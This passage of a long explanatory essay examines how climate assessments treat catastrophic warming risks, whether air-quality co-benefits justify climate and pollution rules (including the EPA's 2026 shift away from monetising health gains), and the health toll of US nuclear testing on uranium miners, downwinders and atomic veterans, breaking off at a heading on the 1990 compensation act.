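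Mentioning each level of warming in proportion to its probability would still give too little attention to high warming, because damage can grow much faster than temperature. Kemp and colleagues make this case most fully. They cite a study in which the yearly chance that the four leading maize regions lose more than a tenth of their harvest rises from 7% at 2°C of warming to 86% at 4°C. They also cite a simulation in which low clouds break up at very high concentrations of carbon dioxide and add about 8°C of warming, a result they call largely speculative.

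*Climate Endgame* proposes research on four questions: whether warming could cause mass extinctions, how it could kill large numbers of people, how societies might fail under stresses such as conflict and financial crisis, and how to combine this evidence with evidence on other global dangers. It defines a global catastrophe as the loss of a quarter of the world's population and severe disruption of systems such as food supply. The 25% threshold is partly arbitrary, but such a definition at least lets researchers discuss the same event.

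### The published answer to Kemp

Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agreed that scientists should study catastrophe but denied that they neglect it. They counted mentions of scenarios instead of temperatures, and found that the highest emissions path, known as RCP8.5 and later SSP5-8.5, accounted for about half of the scenario mentions in the IPCC's recent impact reports. They considered that path implausible. They also considered SSP3-7.0 implausible, because it assumes that the world will still rely heavily on coal and have no climate policy in 2100. Kemp and colleagues had used SSP3-7.0 to project that 2 billion people would live in extreme heat by 2070.

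They propose SSP2-4.5 as a more plausible high-emissions scenario. The IPCC associates it with 2.1–3.5°C of warming by 2100. They cite projections that this warming would cost roughly 2–15% of world output, and that income per person would still more than double in most countries. They also warn that fear of catastrophe can do harm, as when exaggerated forecasts of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s contributed to forced sterilisation and to China's one-child policy. They conclude that more attention to implausible extremes could crowd out work on more likely futures.

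In *Reply to Burgess et al* (2022), Kemp and his co-authors accepted that emissions on the two high paths appear unlikely, but argued that the same temperatures could be reached with lower emissions if the climate responds more strongly than expected or if people go on emitting for longer. They added that disaster could come at any of five stages, from emissions to how people respond, and that a 99% chance of avoiding it at each stage leaves a 5% chance of disaster overall. Nobody has measured the 99%, however, and at 99.9% a stage the overall chance would be 0.5%.

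The two counts are compatible, because a researcher can run a crop model on an extreme emissions path without asking what happens to a country whose harvests fail. IPCC reports probably gave too much space to the highest emissions scenarios and too little to how severe warming might kill large numbers of people. The criticism of emissions scenarios therefore weakens many of the alarming projections in the impact reports but does not answer the questions in *Climate Endgame*.

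The Breakthrough Institute's *Why I Stopped Being A Climate Catastrophist* argues that as estimates of worst-case warming fell to 3°C or less, advocates lowered the threshold for catastrophe from 5°C to 3°C. Kemp and colleagues do define extreme climate change as 3°C or more by 2100, but they give reasons, including the risk of self-reinforcing changes. It is also doubtful that 3°C is the worst case, since Hausfather points out that current policies could still bring more than 4°C.

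### How past projections turned out

Brysse and colleagues support their claim by comparing old projections with later measurements. The IPCC's 2001 report projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 mm a year, but it rose by 3.3 mm a year from 1993 to 2006. In 2007 Arctic summer sea ice shrank below the worst case in the models the IPCC had assessed. The projections also left out the thawing of permafrost, which holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere.

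These reviews overlap a good deal, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent reviews would be. One of them, by Roger Pielke Jr., also found overestimates. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, projected more warming than occurred, and its median projection of sea level rise was too high.

Climate scientists outside the IPCC have sometimes made dramatic forecasts that failed. In his post *The best case for worst case scenarios*, Gavin Schmidt (2019) recalls researchers who predicted the imminent loss of Arctic sea ice in the 2010s by extending a curve. He also mentions a model of collapsing ice shelves whose dramatic result shrank after better statistical analysis. He doubts that scientists hold back out of caution and thinks the IPCC's errors reflect a preference for what can be calculated. Another scientist, commenting under the post as Stefan, replied that bold forecasters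 are the exception and that colleagues ridicule them. He added that consensus drafting favours the lowest common denominator.

| Projection | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Warming, IPCC 1990 | Less warming than projected | Too high |
| Warming, the next three IPCC reports together | In line with measurements | Small |
| Sea level, IPCC 2001 | Rose over 50% faster than projected | Too low |
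| Arctic summer sea ice, models in IPCC 2007 | Fell below the worst case that year | Too low |
| Sea level, IPCC 2013 | Close to measurements since 2007 | Small |
| Sea ice gone in the 2010s, individual scientists | Ice remained | Too high |

The 2013 row comes from Slangen et al. (2022), who found that year's projection "highly consistent" with the measurements. The IPCC's record therefore shows little general bias on temperature but a tendency to underestimate ice loss and sea level rise, though it had reduced that tendency by 2013. Schmidt's explanation fits this pattern at least as well as reticence does, because modellers found ice flow the hardest process to calculate.

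The record tests the IPCC's central estimates much better than its estimates of unlikely outcomes. Thirty years of measurements can show that a typical projection was too low, but an outcome with a 5% chance will usually not occur, whether or not the IPCC judged its probability correctly.

### Sea level in the sixth assessment

In 2021 the IPCC used the term low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes for those that it judges improbable, or cannot give a probability, and that would do great damage. Its treatment of sea level shows how this works:

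1. The authors calculated a likely range from processes they understood fairly well. With very high emissions, it was 0.63–1.01 m by 2100 and 0.98–1.88 m by 2150, compared with the average for 1995–2014.
2. They then considered processes in which they had low confidence, such as the rapid collapse of ice shelves and cliffs.
3. They kept those out of the likely range but published a separate warning. RealClimate (2021) quotes it: a rise approaching 2 m by 2100 and 5 m by 2150 "cannot be ruled out due to deep uncertainty in ice sheet processes".

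The 2007 report made only a small allowance for what its range left out. If ice loss from flow grew in proportion to temperature, the top of the range would rise by 10–20 cm. The report did not rule out larger values but gave no upper bound. The 2021 warning improves on this by putting figures on a much worse case. Even the bottom of the new range for 2100, 0.63 m, is above the top of the 2007 range, 0.59 m, though the two use slightly different periods. Hansen was right that the earlier range was too low. But he considered a rise of several metres nearly certain on the timescale of a century, whereas the IPCC gives about a 17% chance of more than a metre by 2100, not counting the poorly understood processes.

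The warning has no probability attached, so a planner cannot use it in an expected-loss calculation. It also combines an extreme response of the ice with the emissions path that Burgess and colleagues consider implausible. A city that expects emissions close to current policies would learn little from it about its own worst case. The city could still test its plans against the 2 m figure and, for example, build a wall with foundations strong enough for it to be raised later.

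Storylines are another way to examine an outcome without assigning it a probability. Each is a consistent account of how one possible future would unfold, such as how rainfall and heat would change if climate sensitivity were very high. The IPCC's *Technical Summary* devotes a box to "Low-likelihood, High-warming Storylines". Another IPCC illustration combines each emissions scenario with low, middle and high estimates of warming to show how the risks would grow between 2020 and 2090. A storyline can help a government find the weak points in its plans, but not decide how much to spend on one unlikely future instead of another.

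### Plotting the chance of a stated disaster

The British official Simon Sharpe proposed a different kind of graph. *Telling the boiling frog what he needs to know* (Sharpe, 2019) compares two things a science adviser might tell a frog in a slowly heating pot. The adviser could say that the water will be 2°C warmer in five minutes, or that the frog's chance of boiling to death is 1% in five minutes and 100% in twenty, and only the second gives the frog a strong reason to jump.

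Risk involves probability, impact and time. A graph can show two of them clearly if the third stays fixed. Most climate graphs fix the probability, usually at the most likely outcome, and plot impact against time. Sharpe proposes fixing an impact that people want to avoid and plotting its probability against time. Engineers do something similar when they set a maximum chance that a building will collapse in an earthquake.

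Suppose a town's sea wall fails once the sea has risen by 1 m. With very high emissions, the top of the likely range of sea-level rise in 2100 is about 1 m, so the chance of failure by then is roughly 17%. The bottom of the range for 2150 is also about 1 m, so the chance by then is roughly 83%. A graph that showed only the central estimate up to 2100 would stay below 1 m and leave out this risk.

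Sharpe counted about 26 figures in the IPCC's 2014 impacts report that graphed impact over time, and only four that graphed probability over time. Two of those four clearly used a physical threshold, and both were about coral. In the 2018 special report on 1.5°C, four of 17 relevant figures showed probability over time, but only one clearly used a physical threshold.

Someone has to choose the threshold before the scientists start work. Sharpe found this a bigger obstacle than the science, because policymakers may not know what to fear until they have seen some results. Where scientists cannot calculate a threshold's probability, he suggests verbal terms such as "possible". *The risk of climate ruin* (Bettis, Dietz and Silver, 2016) draws on insurance regulation, which requires companies to hold capital to guard against bankruptcy. Under this approach, governments would decide how large a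 risk of the very worst outcome they accept, and set emissions accordingly.

### The seventh assessment

In February 2025, governments approved outlines for the three main reports of the IPCC's seventh assessment. The physical science report is due to include a chapter on abrupt changes, low-likelihood high-impact events and tipping points. The same year, modellers designing the new scenarios wrote that emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5 had become implausible, and proposed a new highest scenario with lower emissions. The next assessment may therefore address both the complaint that the IPCC neglected extreme climate responses and the complaint that it relied too much on extreme emissions scenarios.

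It is less clear whether the IPCC will define catastrophe. Benjamin Preston of the research organisation RAND, a coordinating lead author of the previous two assessments, noted in *IPCC's Next Assessment Needs to Tackle the Complexities of Catastrophic Risk* (Modern Diplomacy, 2024) that the sixth assessment used the words "catastrophic" and "existential" sparingly in more than 10,000 pages and defined neither. He asked for agreed criteria for such risks, more work on high-end scenarios, and studies of how local damage could grow into a global disaster. The IPCC can meet the last two requests only if researchers publish the studies in time. Governments would probably also have to approve any definition line by line, and those wary of paying for loss and damage may resist a label that could strengthen claims against them.

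## Do the air-quality gains from climate policy hold up?

Nobody knows how likely 5°C of warming is, but researchers can roughly estimate how many people die from breathing dirty air, and the two problems share a cause. A coal-fired power station emits carbon dioxide along with soot, sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, and the last two form more fine particles (PM2.5) in the air. Burning less coal cuts all of these emissions. *Air quality co-benefits for human health and agriculture counterbalance costs* estimates that air pollution caused 5.6–6.6 million early deaths in 2016. It adds that the gains from cleaner air are mainly local and short-term, while the benefits of avoided warming are global and take decades. So when the health gains alone cover the cost, a country has reason to cut emissions even if it doubts the danger of extreme warming and expects its neighbours to do nothing.

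### From tonnes to dollars

Economists use a chain of models to put a dollar value on the health effects of emissions. In *Health co-benefits from air pollution and mitigation costs of the Paris Agreement*, Markandya, Sampedro and colleagues (2018) used an energy and economic model to estimate what each region would emit and what the cuts would cost. They then used an air-quality model to convert the emissions into concentrations of particles and ozone, and the concentrations into early deaths. They multiplied the deaths by the value of a statistical life, the measure that Shulman and Thornley used for catastrophes.

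An invented region of 10 million people, in which 80,000 die each year, shows how the steps fit together.

1. The region closes coal plants that emit 10 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.
2. An air-quality model estimates that the average PM2.5 level falls by 0.5 micrograms per cubic metre.
3. Suppose that death rates rise by 6% for every 10 micrograms, a typical result of American studies that followed people for many years. The fall of 0.5 then lowers deaths by 0.3%, or 240 a year.
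4. Markandya and colleagues took a value of $1.8–4.5 million per death for rich countries and added 10% for illness. On those values the gain is $475 million to $1.19 billion a year, or about $48–119 per tonne of carbon dioxide.

Steps 3 and 4 are the most disputed. If the region's air were already within the US limit of 9 micrograms, and particles below that limit were harmless, the 240 deaths would fall to zero. Most air-pollution researchers think the harm continues below the limit, much as regulators assume for radiation, but the evidence at those levels is thinner.

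The value assigned to a life also depends on income. Markandya and colleagues scaled it by income per person to the power of 0.8, so a death in a country with a tenth of the rich-country income counts for 16% as much. They acknowledge the moral problem with this. The lower value is defensible when a poor country is deciding how to spend its own money, because it reflects what people there can afford to pay for safety. But in a worldwide total it puts a low value on deaths in India, and China and India together account for more than half of the deaths in every scenario.

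### What the global studies found

West, Smith and colleagues (2013), in *Co-benefits of mitigating global greenhouse gas emissions for future air quality*, compared a future with strong emissions cuts to one without. The cuts would avoid 0.5 million early deaths in 2030, 1.3 million in 2050 and 2.2 million in 2100. Most earlier studies had looked only at local, near-term effects, but this one also included pollution that drifts between continents, changes in population, and the effect of a warmer climate on air quality. It valued the gains at $50–380 per tonne of carbon dioxide. That is more than it would cost to avoid the last and most expensive tonne in 2030 or 2050, but only within the low end of the range of costs in 2100.

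Markandya and colleagues compared the total health gains from climate policy with its total costs for 2020–2050. Under the pledges countries had made at the time of the study, air-pollution deaths would fall by only about 5%. They would fall by 21–27% under policies that hold warming to 2°C, and by 28–32% under policies that hold it to 1.5°C. The health gains would be 1.4 to 2.45 times the costs, depending on the target and how countries shared the emissions cuts.

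The lower ratio could fall below 1 if a life is valued at the bottom of the range, which runs from $1.8 million to $4.5 million. If the published ratios correspond to the middle of that range, using the bottom would reduce 1.4 to 0.8 and 2.45 to 1.4. The strictest policies might then cost more than they saved in health, and a government would need the climate benefits to justify them.

The ratio also varies widely between countries. Health gains alone covered the cost in China and India, but only 10–41% of it in the United States and 7–84% in the European Union, where the air is already much cleaner. Tightening the target from 2°C to 1.5°C brought a further net gain of $3.28–8.4 trillion in India and $0.27–2.31 trillion in China, but no net gain elsewhere. *A Source Apportionment and Emission Scenario Assessment* reports a similar pattern for electricity generation alone. If each country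 stayed on course for its net-zero date, India would avoid 136,000 deaths in 2040, China 71,000 and the United States 17,000, even though India's target year of 2070 is the latest in the G20.

*National climate action can ameliorate, perpetuate, or exacerbate international air pollution inequalities* gives a newer estimate of 0.32–1.32 million avoided deaths in 2040. This is in line with West and colleagues, but the spread matters more. Three scenarios with the same warming limit avoid 0.51, 0.79 and 1.03 million deaths because they assume different paths of economic development. The study also compares every scenario with a worst case in which countries develop badly and have no climate policy, so some of the avoided deaths come from better development, which might have cleaned the air without climate policy.

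The main weakness of all such estimates is that they depend on assumptions about how quickly countries will tighten pollution controls regardless of climate policy. Markandya and colleagues assume that countries tighten these controls as they grow richer. If a country does so faster than they assume, climate policy has less soot left to remove and the co-benefit shrinks.

The gains are also less immediate than their advocates often imply. *How will air quality effects on human health, crops and ecosystems change* describes a study by Drew Shindell and colleagues in which faster cuts in carbon dioxide prevent 153 million (±43 million) early deaths between 2020 and 2100. About 40% of these, or some 60 million, would be prevented in the first four decades. That is far sooner than most of the benefit from a cooler climate, but the rest would come later.

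### Where clean air and a stable climate conflict

A coal plant can fit equipment that removes sulphur and soot from its exhaust and still emit carbon dioxide. The equipment uses power, so the plant burns slightly more coal for each unit of electricity it sells. Climate measures can also worsen air quality. Burning wood instead of gas may lower net carbon emissions, but it releases more fine particles.

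Gas turbines show both conflicts on a small scale. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026) covers a rule on new turbines. The equipment that removes nitrogen oxides lowers a turbine's efficiency by 0.3% and leaks about a tenth of a ton of ammonia, which also forms PM2.5, for every ton of nitrogen oxides it removes. Large, highly efficient turbines turn 38.8% of the fuel's energy into electricity, compared with 34.4% for older designs, so they burn about 11% less gas for the same output, but they emit more nitrogen oxides. The rule therefore allows them a looser limit.

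Sulphur causes the most serious conflict between air-quality and climate goals. Sulphate particles reflect sunlight and brighten clouds, which cools the planet and offsets part of the warming from greenhouse gases. Rain removes the particles within a week or two, whereas much of the carbon dioxide from the same chimney stays in the air for centuries. When a government cuts sulphur emissions, the warming they had offset appears quickly.

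The IPCC's 2021 report estimated that greenhouse gases had warmed the planet by 1.0–2.0°C and that other human influences, mainly aerosol particles, had offset 0–0.8°C of this. Samset and colleagues (2025), in *East Asian aerosol cleanup has likely contributed to the recent acceleration in global warming*, estimated that cutting East Asian sulphur emissions by roughly 75%, mostly in China, added about 0.07°C. China in effect made a trade similar to the one Gates described, accepting this warming to reduce a major present cause of death. But the sulphur had only postponed the warming, which would have appeared whenever China stopped burning coal.

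The size of the offset also matters for tail risk. If particles have been offsetting close to 0.8°C of warming, greenhouse gases alone would have warmed the planet much more than the measured rise, and the climate is probably more sensitive than the central estimate. Clean air policies would then expose a warming problem that was already worse than it appeared.

Climate policy avoids part of this conflict because it cuts sulphur and carbon dioxide together. *Emissions of Carbonaceous Particulate Matter and Ultrafine Particles from Vehicles* reports that Shindell and colleagues found "minimal climate disbenefits" from their faster cuts. Filters alone do not cut carbon dioxide, so a government that cleans its air with them has more reason to cut carbon dioxide or methane as well.

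### Counting soot deaths in US rules

American regulators have argued for more than a decade about whether they may count the benefits of reducing one pollutant when justifying a rule aimed at another. The dispute began with the Mercury and Air Toxics Standards of 2012, which limited mercury and other toxic metals from coal- and oil-fired power stations. The Clean Power Plan of 2015, which courts never allowed to take effect, would have limited carbon dioxide from power stations.

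The table gives the EPA's own estimates. The mercury figures are the ones the Supreme Court cited in *Michigan v. EPA* in 2015, and the Clean Power Plan figures come from the agency's analysis of one of two versions. Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* gives the figures for the 2024 soot limit.

| Rule | Yearly cost | Gains from the target pollutant | Gains from other pollutants, mostly PM2.5 |
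|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury rule | $9.6 billion | $4–6 million | about $37–90 billion |
| Clean Power Plan, in 2030 | $8.4 billion | $20 billion | $14–34 billion |
| Soot limit, in 2032 | $0.59 billion | $22–46 billion after costs | none needed |

The mercury rule costs at least 1,600 times its measured direct gain and passes a cost-benefit test only because it also reduces soot. The estimate of the direct gain is far too low, since the EPA put a dollar value only on the IQ that children lose when their mothers eat freshwater fish caught by anglers, leaving out ocean fish and any effect on the heart. The Clean Power Plan relied less on such side benefits, because its climate gains alone would have covered its cost unless the EPA had overstated them by more than half.

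Critics say that an agency that wants less soot should regulate soot under the part of the law Congress wrote for it, instead of using soot deaths to justify any rule it likes. In its 2026 analysis, the EPA complains that gains from PM2.5 and ozone made up "most, if not all" of the monetised benefits of many rules on other pollutants. Even defenders of the mercury rule rely on these gains. In *EPA Dismantles Protections for Mercury and Air Toxics From Power Plants*, Earthjustice, an environmental law group fighting the rule's partial repeal, credits the rule with saving up to 11,000 lives a year. That figure is the upper end of the EPA's original estimate of deaths avoided by reducing PM2.5 rather than mercury.

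The argument for counting a climate rule's air-quality gains is that a person the rule saves from a heart attack is alive whatever the rule's purpose. A presidential order in force since 1993 directs agencies to assess all costs and benefits, and they routinely count unintended harms against a rule, so ignoring unintended gains would bias the result. These are good reasons to count the gains. A large co-benefit shows that a rule is better than doing nothing, but it does not show that the rule is the best way to get the gain.

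Suppose a mercury rule costs $10 billion and brings $40 billion of soot gains, while a rule on soot alone would cost $3 billion and bring $36 billion. The mercury rule costs $7 billion more for an extra $4 billion of soot gains, so it is worth choosing only if the fall in mercury is worth at least $3 billion. Regulators who compared the rules this way would answer most of the critics' complaint and still count every life saved. The comparison is fair only if regulators could legally and politically adopt the soot rule, and often they could not.

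In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the EPA had to consider cost before deciding to regulate mercury, but it left open how to weigh costs and whether to count co-benefits. Since then the answer has changed with the president. National Law Review's *The EPA's MATS Repeal May Signal a Broader Shift on Ancillary Benefits* (2026) reports that the EPA decided in 2020 to compare costs mainly with direct benefits, reversed itself in 2023 and 2024 while tightening the limits, and repealed the tighter limits in February 2026. The agency estimated that the repeal would save power companies $69–78 million a year, but it put no dollar value on the health effects. According to National Law Review's *EPA Repeals the 2024 Updates to the Mercury and Air Toxics Standards* (2026), the EPA's stated reasons included a cost of about $11.1 million per ton of toxic metals removed and a remaining cancer risk below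 one in a million at every coal plant.

### The EPA drops its dollar values

By then the EPA had gone further. On 12 January 2026 it released the turbine rule and announced that it would no longer put a dollar value on the gains from cutting PM2.5 or ozone in any rule until it was confident in its models, though it would still count tons of emissions. It said its past figures had given the public "a false sense of precision". It objected in particular to using one national average value per ton of pollution avoided, because a ton emitted upwind of a large city does more harm than one emitted in empty country. It also doubted the gains in places where the air already meets the legal limits, and said it might in future separate them from gains above the limits.

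Some of this criticism is fair. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Valuing the Benefits of Reducing Fine Particles* (2026) agrees that the EPA used to put "a thumb on the scale" but argues that the answer cannot be to leave the benefits out altogether. Joseph Goffman, who ran the agency's air office under President Biden, told Bloomberg that it could publish a range (Hirji, *EPA will no longer consider value of human health benefits*). The EPA complains that it used to give single figures, but its estimates for all three rules in the table were already ranges.

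The agency also requires less certainty for cost estimates than for benefit estimates. It published an estimate that the turbine rule will save companies $34–87 million over eight years, at a 3% discount rate, even though that figure rests on a guess that they will build two to four of the most efficient turbines every five years. Carrie Jenks of Harvard told Axios that the approach wrongly implies that cost estimates are more precise than benefit estimates. If a regulator will not put a dollar value on a harm as well studied as soot until its models improve, it will rarely put one on a catastrophe.

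The EPA expects the turbine rule itself to cut nitrogen oxides by only 15–296 tons a year by 2032. A stricter version proposed in 2024 was projected to bring health gains of up to $670 million, according to Reilly (2026), in *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule*. Critics worry more about the larger rules that follow. Richard Revesz, an environmental law expert at New York University, argued in KIOS's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026) that a benefit without a dollar figure is easier to ignore when the costs still have one. The agency replied that not pricing health gains is different from not valuing them.

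Some lawyers and health researchers expect the change to matter less than Revesz fears, because much of American air law does not use cost-benefit analysis. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) notes that Congress told the agency to set many limits without weighing industry's costs against the dollar value of health gains. Michael Brauer of the research centre IHME agrees in Samantaroy's *Monetary Cost of Air Pollution’s Health Impacts Dropped from EPA Assessments* (2026). He adds that judges may ask for the missing health side of the analysis, which could hurt the agency in court.

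In June 2026 a federal appeals court in Washington refused to cancel the 2024 soot limit of 9 micrograms, Shepardson and Volcovici report in *U.S. court rejects EPA bid to ease regulations for coal-fired power plants*. The judges found no merit in the Trump administration's argument that the EPA under Biden had acted unlawfully by ignoring costs when it set the limit. The ruling protects the largest source of soot gains, but it did not concern dollar values. The challenges to the mercury repeal, which environmental groups and a coalition of states filed in the same court in March, could settle how the law treats them. Under a 1983 Supreme Court precedent, an agency acts unlawfully if it entirely fails to consider an important aspect of a problem. In late June, National Law Review reported that the two sides had not yet filed significant arguments on the merits.

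Another case may raise the issue more directly for the climate. In September 2026 the EPA revoked most of the Biden-era limits on greenhouse gases from power stations, and environmental and health groups sued within days (Gopal, 2026, *Environmental and Public Health Groups Sue Over the Trump EPA’s Latest Attempt*). Earlier greenhouse gas rules relied heavily on health co-benefits, so a judge may have to decide whether the agency can leave those benefits out when it revokes such a rule.

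### Whether the health argument wins support

Many campaigners hope that clean air will persuade people who are unmoved by climate warnings. *Co-benefits of addressing climate change can motivate action around the world* (Bain et al., 2016) surveyed 6,196 people in 24 countries. People were more willing to act if they believed that climate action would bring economic and scientific progress, or a more caring society, and the link was about as strong as it was for believing that climate change is important. This held even among people who doubted that climate change was real.

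In *Simple reframing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy*, Bernauer and McGrath (2016) varied the reason given for cutting emissions in two experiments with 1,675 people in total. Arguments about health, jobs and technology, or community won no more support than the usual argument about climate risk.

The two results conflict less than their titles suggest. Bain and colleagues measured existing beliefs, and someone who favours climate action for other reasons may well assume that it has many benefits. Bernauer and McGrath tested whether changing a message had an effect, which is what a campaigner needs to know. Even the more hopeful study, by Bain and colleagues, offers little support for leading with clean air, because reduced pollution and disease was not one of the two kinds of co-benefit that stood out in the 24 countries.

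The findings of later, larger studies fall between the two. *Positive, global, and health or environment framing bolsters public support for climate policies* (Dasandi and colleagues, 2022) tested messages on 7,500 people in China, Germany, India, Britain and the United States. Messages about health did better than those on some other themes, but so did messages about the environment, which campaigners already use. *Fighting Climate Change* (Dechezleprêtre, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 40,000 people in 20 countries. Telling them about the effects of climate change did little to raise their support, but explaining how a policy works and who gains from it raised support substantially in many countries. This suggests that saying a particular policy will clean the air in a particular city is more likely to raise support than saying in general that climate action is good for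 health.

Jeff Holmstead, who ran the EPA's air office under George W. Bush, told Axios that in recent years the agency has used its dollar figures mostly to win public and political support, and hardly at all to make decisions. If he is right, the experiments suggest that the figures were never very effective for their main use. Losing them would matter most to people who have to read the analysis, such as judges and the White House officials who review each rule.

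## Downwinders, uranium miners and atomic veterans

Climate rules that guard against extreme warming also protect people from soot. By contrast, the American nuclear weapons programme, which its defenders justified as protection against a far worse catastrophe, made thousands of people ill through the building and testing of bombs. Congress later recognised three main groups of these people: uranium miners, who dug the ore; downwinders, who lived where fallout from the tests came down; and atomic veterans, who took part in the tests as soldiers and sailors.

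The United States carried out 1,054 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act (RECA)* (2026). It exploded 101 of them in the open air on its mainland, starting with Trinity in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, followed by 100 at the Nevada Test Site between 1951 and 1962. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that made the bombs, knew by 1955 that fallout worried people nearby. Commissioner Thomas Murray told his colleagues, "We must not let anything interfere with this series of tests—nothing."

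Expected loss gives some support to Murray's priorities. If a war would kill 100 million people and the tests lowered its yearly chance by one in 100,000, they prevented 1,000 expected deaths a year. But there was no way to measure that effect, and nobody asked the people living and working nearby whether they accepted the risk.

### Uranium miners

Uranium ore gives off radon, a radioactive gas that decays into solid particles that lodge in miners' lungs. European doctors had known for decades that miners in Saxony and Bohemia, where the rock contains uranium, often died of lung cancer. When mining boomed on the Colorado Plateau, where Utah, Colorado, Arizona and New Mexico meet, the Atomic Energy Commission bought the ore but maintained that the states were responsible for safety inside the mines.

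The US Public Health Service began to study uranium miners around 1950. Mining companies gave its researchers access on the understanding that they would not alarm the men, so doctors examined miners for years without telling them about the suspected danger. The researchers did tell officials, reporting by 1952 that radon levels were dangerous and that ventilation would lower them. Their study showed a clear excess of lung cancer by the early 1960s, but the federal government did not enforce a radon limit until around the end of the decade. A presidential advisory committee concluded in 1995 that officials had known enough to act much earlier, and that several hundred miners had died of lung cancer.

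Many of the miners were Navajo. Nearly 30 million tons of ore came out of Navajo land between 1944 and 1986, according to Native News Online. Robert Roscoe and colleagues at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health followed 757 Navajo miners from the Public Health Service study between 1960 and 1990. The men died of lung cancer 3.3 times as often as expected. Deaths from tuberculosis and deaths from dust diseases and other lung disease were each 2.6 times as common as expected.

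Smoking does not explain the excess lung cancer among Navajo miners, because few Navajo men smoked heavily. Frank Gilliland and colleagues found that 63 of 94 Navajo men diagnosed with lung cancer between 1969 and 1993 had mined uranium. Among white miners who had never smoked, 14 died of lung cancer, compared with about one expected death.

### Downwinders

Fallout contains iodine-131, which lands on pasture, passes into cows' milk and collects in the thyroid glands of people who drink it. Children get the largest doses because their thyroids are small and they drink a lot of milk. The Atomic Energy Commission assured people near the Nevada site that they were in no danger, although it had reasons for doubt. In 1953 ranchers in the region lost more than 4,000 sheep after a series of tests, and the commission blamed poor feeding. It told makers of photographic film where fallout was likely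 to go so that they could protect their stock, but it did not warn dairy farmers. In the early 1960s Harold Knapp, one of the commission's scientists, calculated that children in St George, Utah, might have received very large thyroid doses from milk, and officials resisted publishing his work.

Congress ordered a study of radioactive iodine from the Nevada tests in the early 1980s, and the National Cancer Institute published it in 1997. The institute's central estimate was that the tests would cause 49,000 extra thyroid cancers, with a range of 11,300 to 212,000, mostly among Americans who were children in the 1950s. The range is wide because officials measured fallout in few places and because the estimate assumes that risk rises in proportion to dose, which is hard to check at low doses. Most people with thyroid cancer survive it.

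The evidence on leukaemia is more direct, though it comes from few cases. Researchers at the University of Utah compared 1,177 people who had died of leukaemia with people who had died of other causes. Those with the highest estimated doses had about 1.7 times the odds of leukaemia, a barely statistically significant result. The excess was much larger, nearly eightfold, among people who were under 20 during the fallout and died of acute leukaemia before 1964. A real effect should be strongest in that group, but the numbers were small.

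Downwinders in New Mexico waited longer. The army neither warned nor evacuated families living within 20 miles of the Trinity test. Many drank rainwater from cisterns and milk from their own animals. In 2020 the NCI estimated that the fallout would cause several hundred extra cancers, mostly of the thyroid, among the roughly 580,000 people who lived in the state in 1945. Its researchers had few measurements from the time and reconstructed diets partly from interviews with elderly residents.

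### Atomic veterans

About 235,000 servicemen took part in American open-air tests. In Nevada some watched from trenches and then marched towards the blast site, and in the Pacific sailors scrubbed contaminated ships. Military planners wanted troops closer than the seven miles that earlier rules required, and the commission allowed this despite the objections of its medical director, Shields Warren. Many men had no badge to record their dose, and secrecy rules stopped them from discussing the tests until 1996.

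In the first study, which alarmed people, federal researchers traced 3,224 men who had been at a 1957 nuclear test called Smoky and found nine cases of leukaemia, where they expected 3.5. But they had chosen that test because one of its veterans had come forward with leukaemia, and choosing a group because of a known case inflates the result.

Larger studies found much less. In 2000 the Institute of Medicine compared about 70,000 participants in five test series with about 65,000 similar servicemen. The participants died of leukaemia 14% more often, a difference that could easily be due to chance, although the excess was about 50% among men at the Nevada tests. John Boice and colleagues later followed 114,270 veterans to 2010 and found that leukaemia deaths did not rise with dose, but they found an excess of mesothelioma, probably caused by asbestos on naval ships.

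These weak results do not show that the tests were harmless, because the study could rule out only a large effect. Boice and colleagues put the average dose to the bone marrow at 6 milligray, which studies of nuclear workers suggest would raise leukaemia deaths by about 2%. Detecting a 2% rise with the usual margin of two standard errors would require about 10,000 leukaemia deaths, and this study had 710. The doses are also uncertain. The National Research Council reported in 2003 that the military's upper estimates for individual veterans were often too low.

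### Why nobody can trace one cancer to a dose

Doctors have no test that reliably separates a cancer caused by fallout from one with another cause. Researchers can only estimate what share of a group's cancers the exposure caused, by dividing the extra cases by all the cases. The NCI estimated 49,000 extra thyroid cancers, on top of about 400,000 that the same population would have had anyway, so the share is 49,000 ÷ 449,000, or 11%. The table applies the same calculation to the other groups.

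| Group and disease | Finding | Share of cases that the exposure caused |
|---|---|---|
| White miners who never smoked, lung cancer | 14 deaths, 1.1 expected | 92% |
| Navajo miners, lung cancer | 3.3 times the expected deaths | 70% |
| Americans exposed to Nevada iodine, thyroid cancer | 49,000 extra cases | 11% (3–35%) |
| Atomic veterans, leukaemia | About 2% extra deaths, calculated from dose | 2% |

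American civil courts generally ask whether an exposure more likely than not caused the illness, which means a share above 50%. Most of the miners with lung cancer would meet that standard, while the average thyroid patient and the average veteran would not. If the NCI's estimate is right, the nuclear tests gave 49,000 people thyroid cancer, and a rule that required this proof would pay almost none of them. Paying every patient would compensate about eight people whose cancers had other causes for each one whose cancer came from fallout. Doses also varied widely, so children in southern Utah would have a much higher share than people in places like California.

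### The lawsuits

Downwinders sued the government over the tests in *Allen v. United States*. In 1982 Judge Bruce Jenkins tried 24 sample cases out of nearly 1,200, and in 1984 he found for ten of the claimants. An appeals court reversed him in 1987, holding that the conduct of the tests, including the warnings, was a policy choice that Congress had left to officials' discretion. American law does not allow people to sue the government over such choices. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

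The Navajo miners lost for the same reason, although their medical evidence was far stronger. Their trial judge wrote that the tragedy cried out for redress but that only Congress could provide it. Veterans could hardly sue, because the Supreme Court had ruled in 1950 that service members cannot claim damages from the government for injuries arising from their service. In 1988 Congress gave them disability benefits for a list of cancers instead.

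### The 1990 Act

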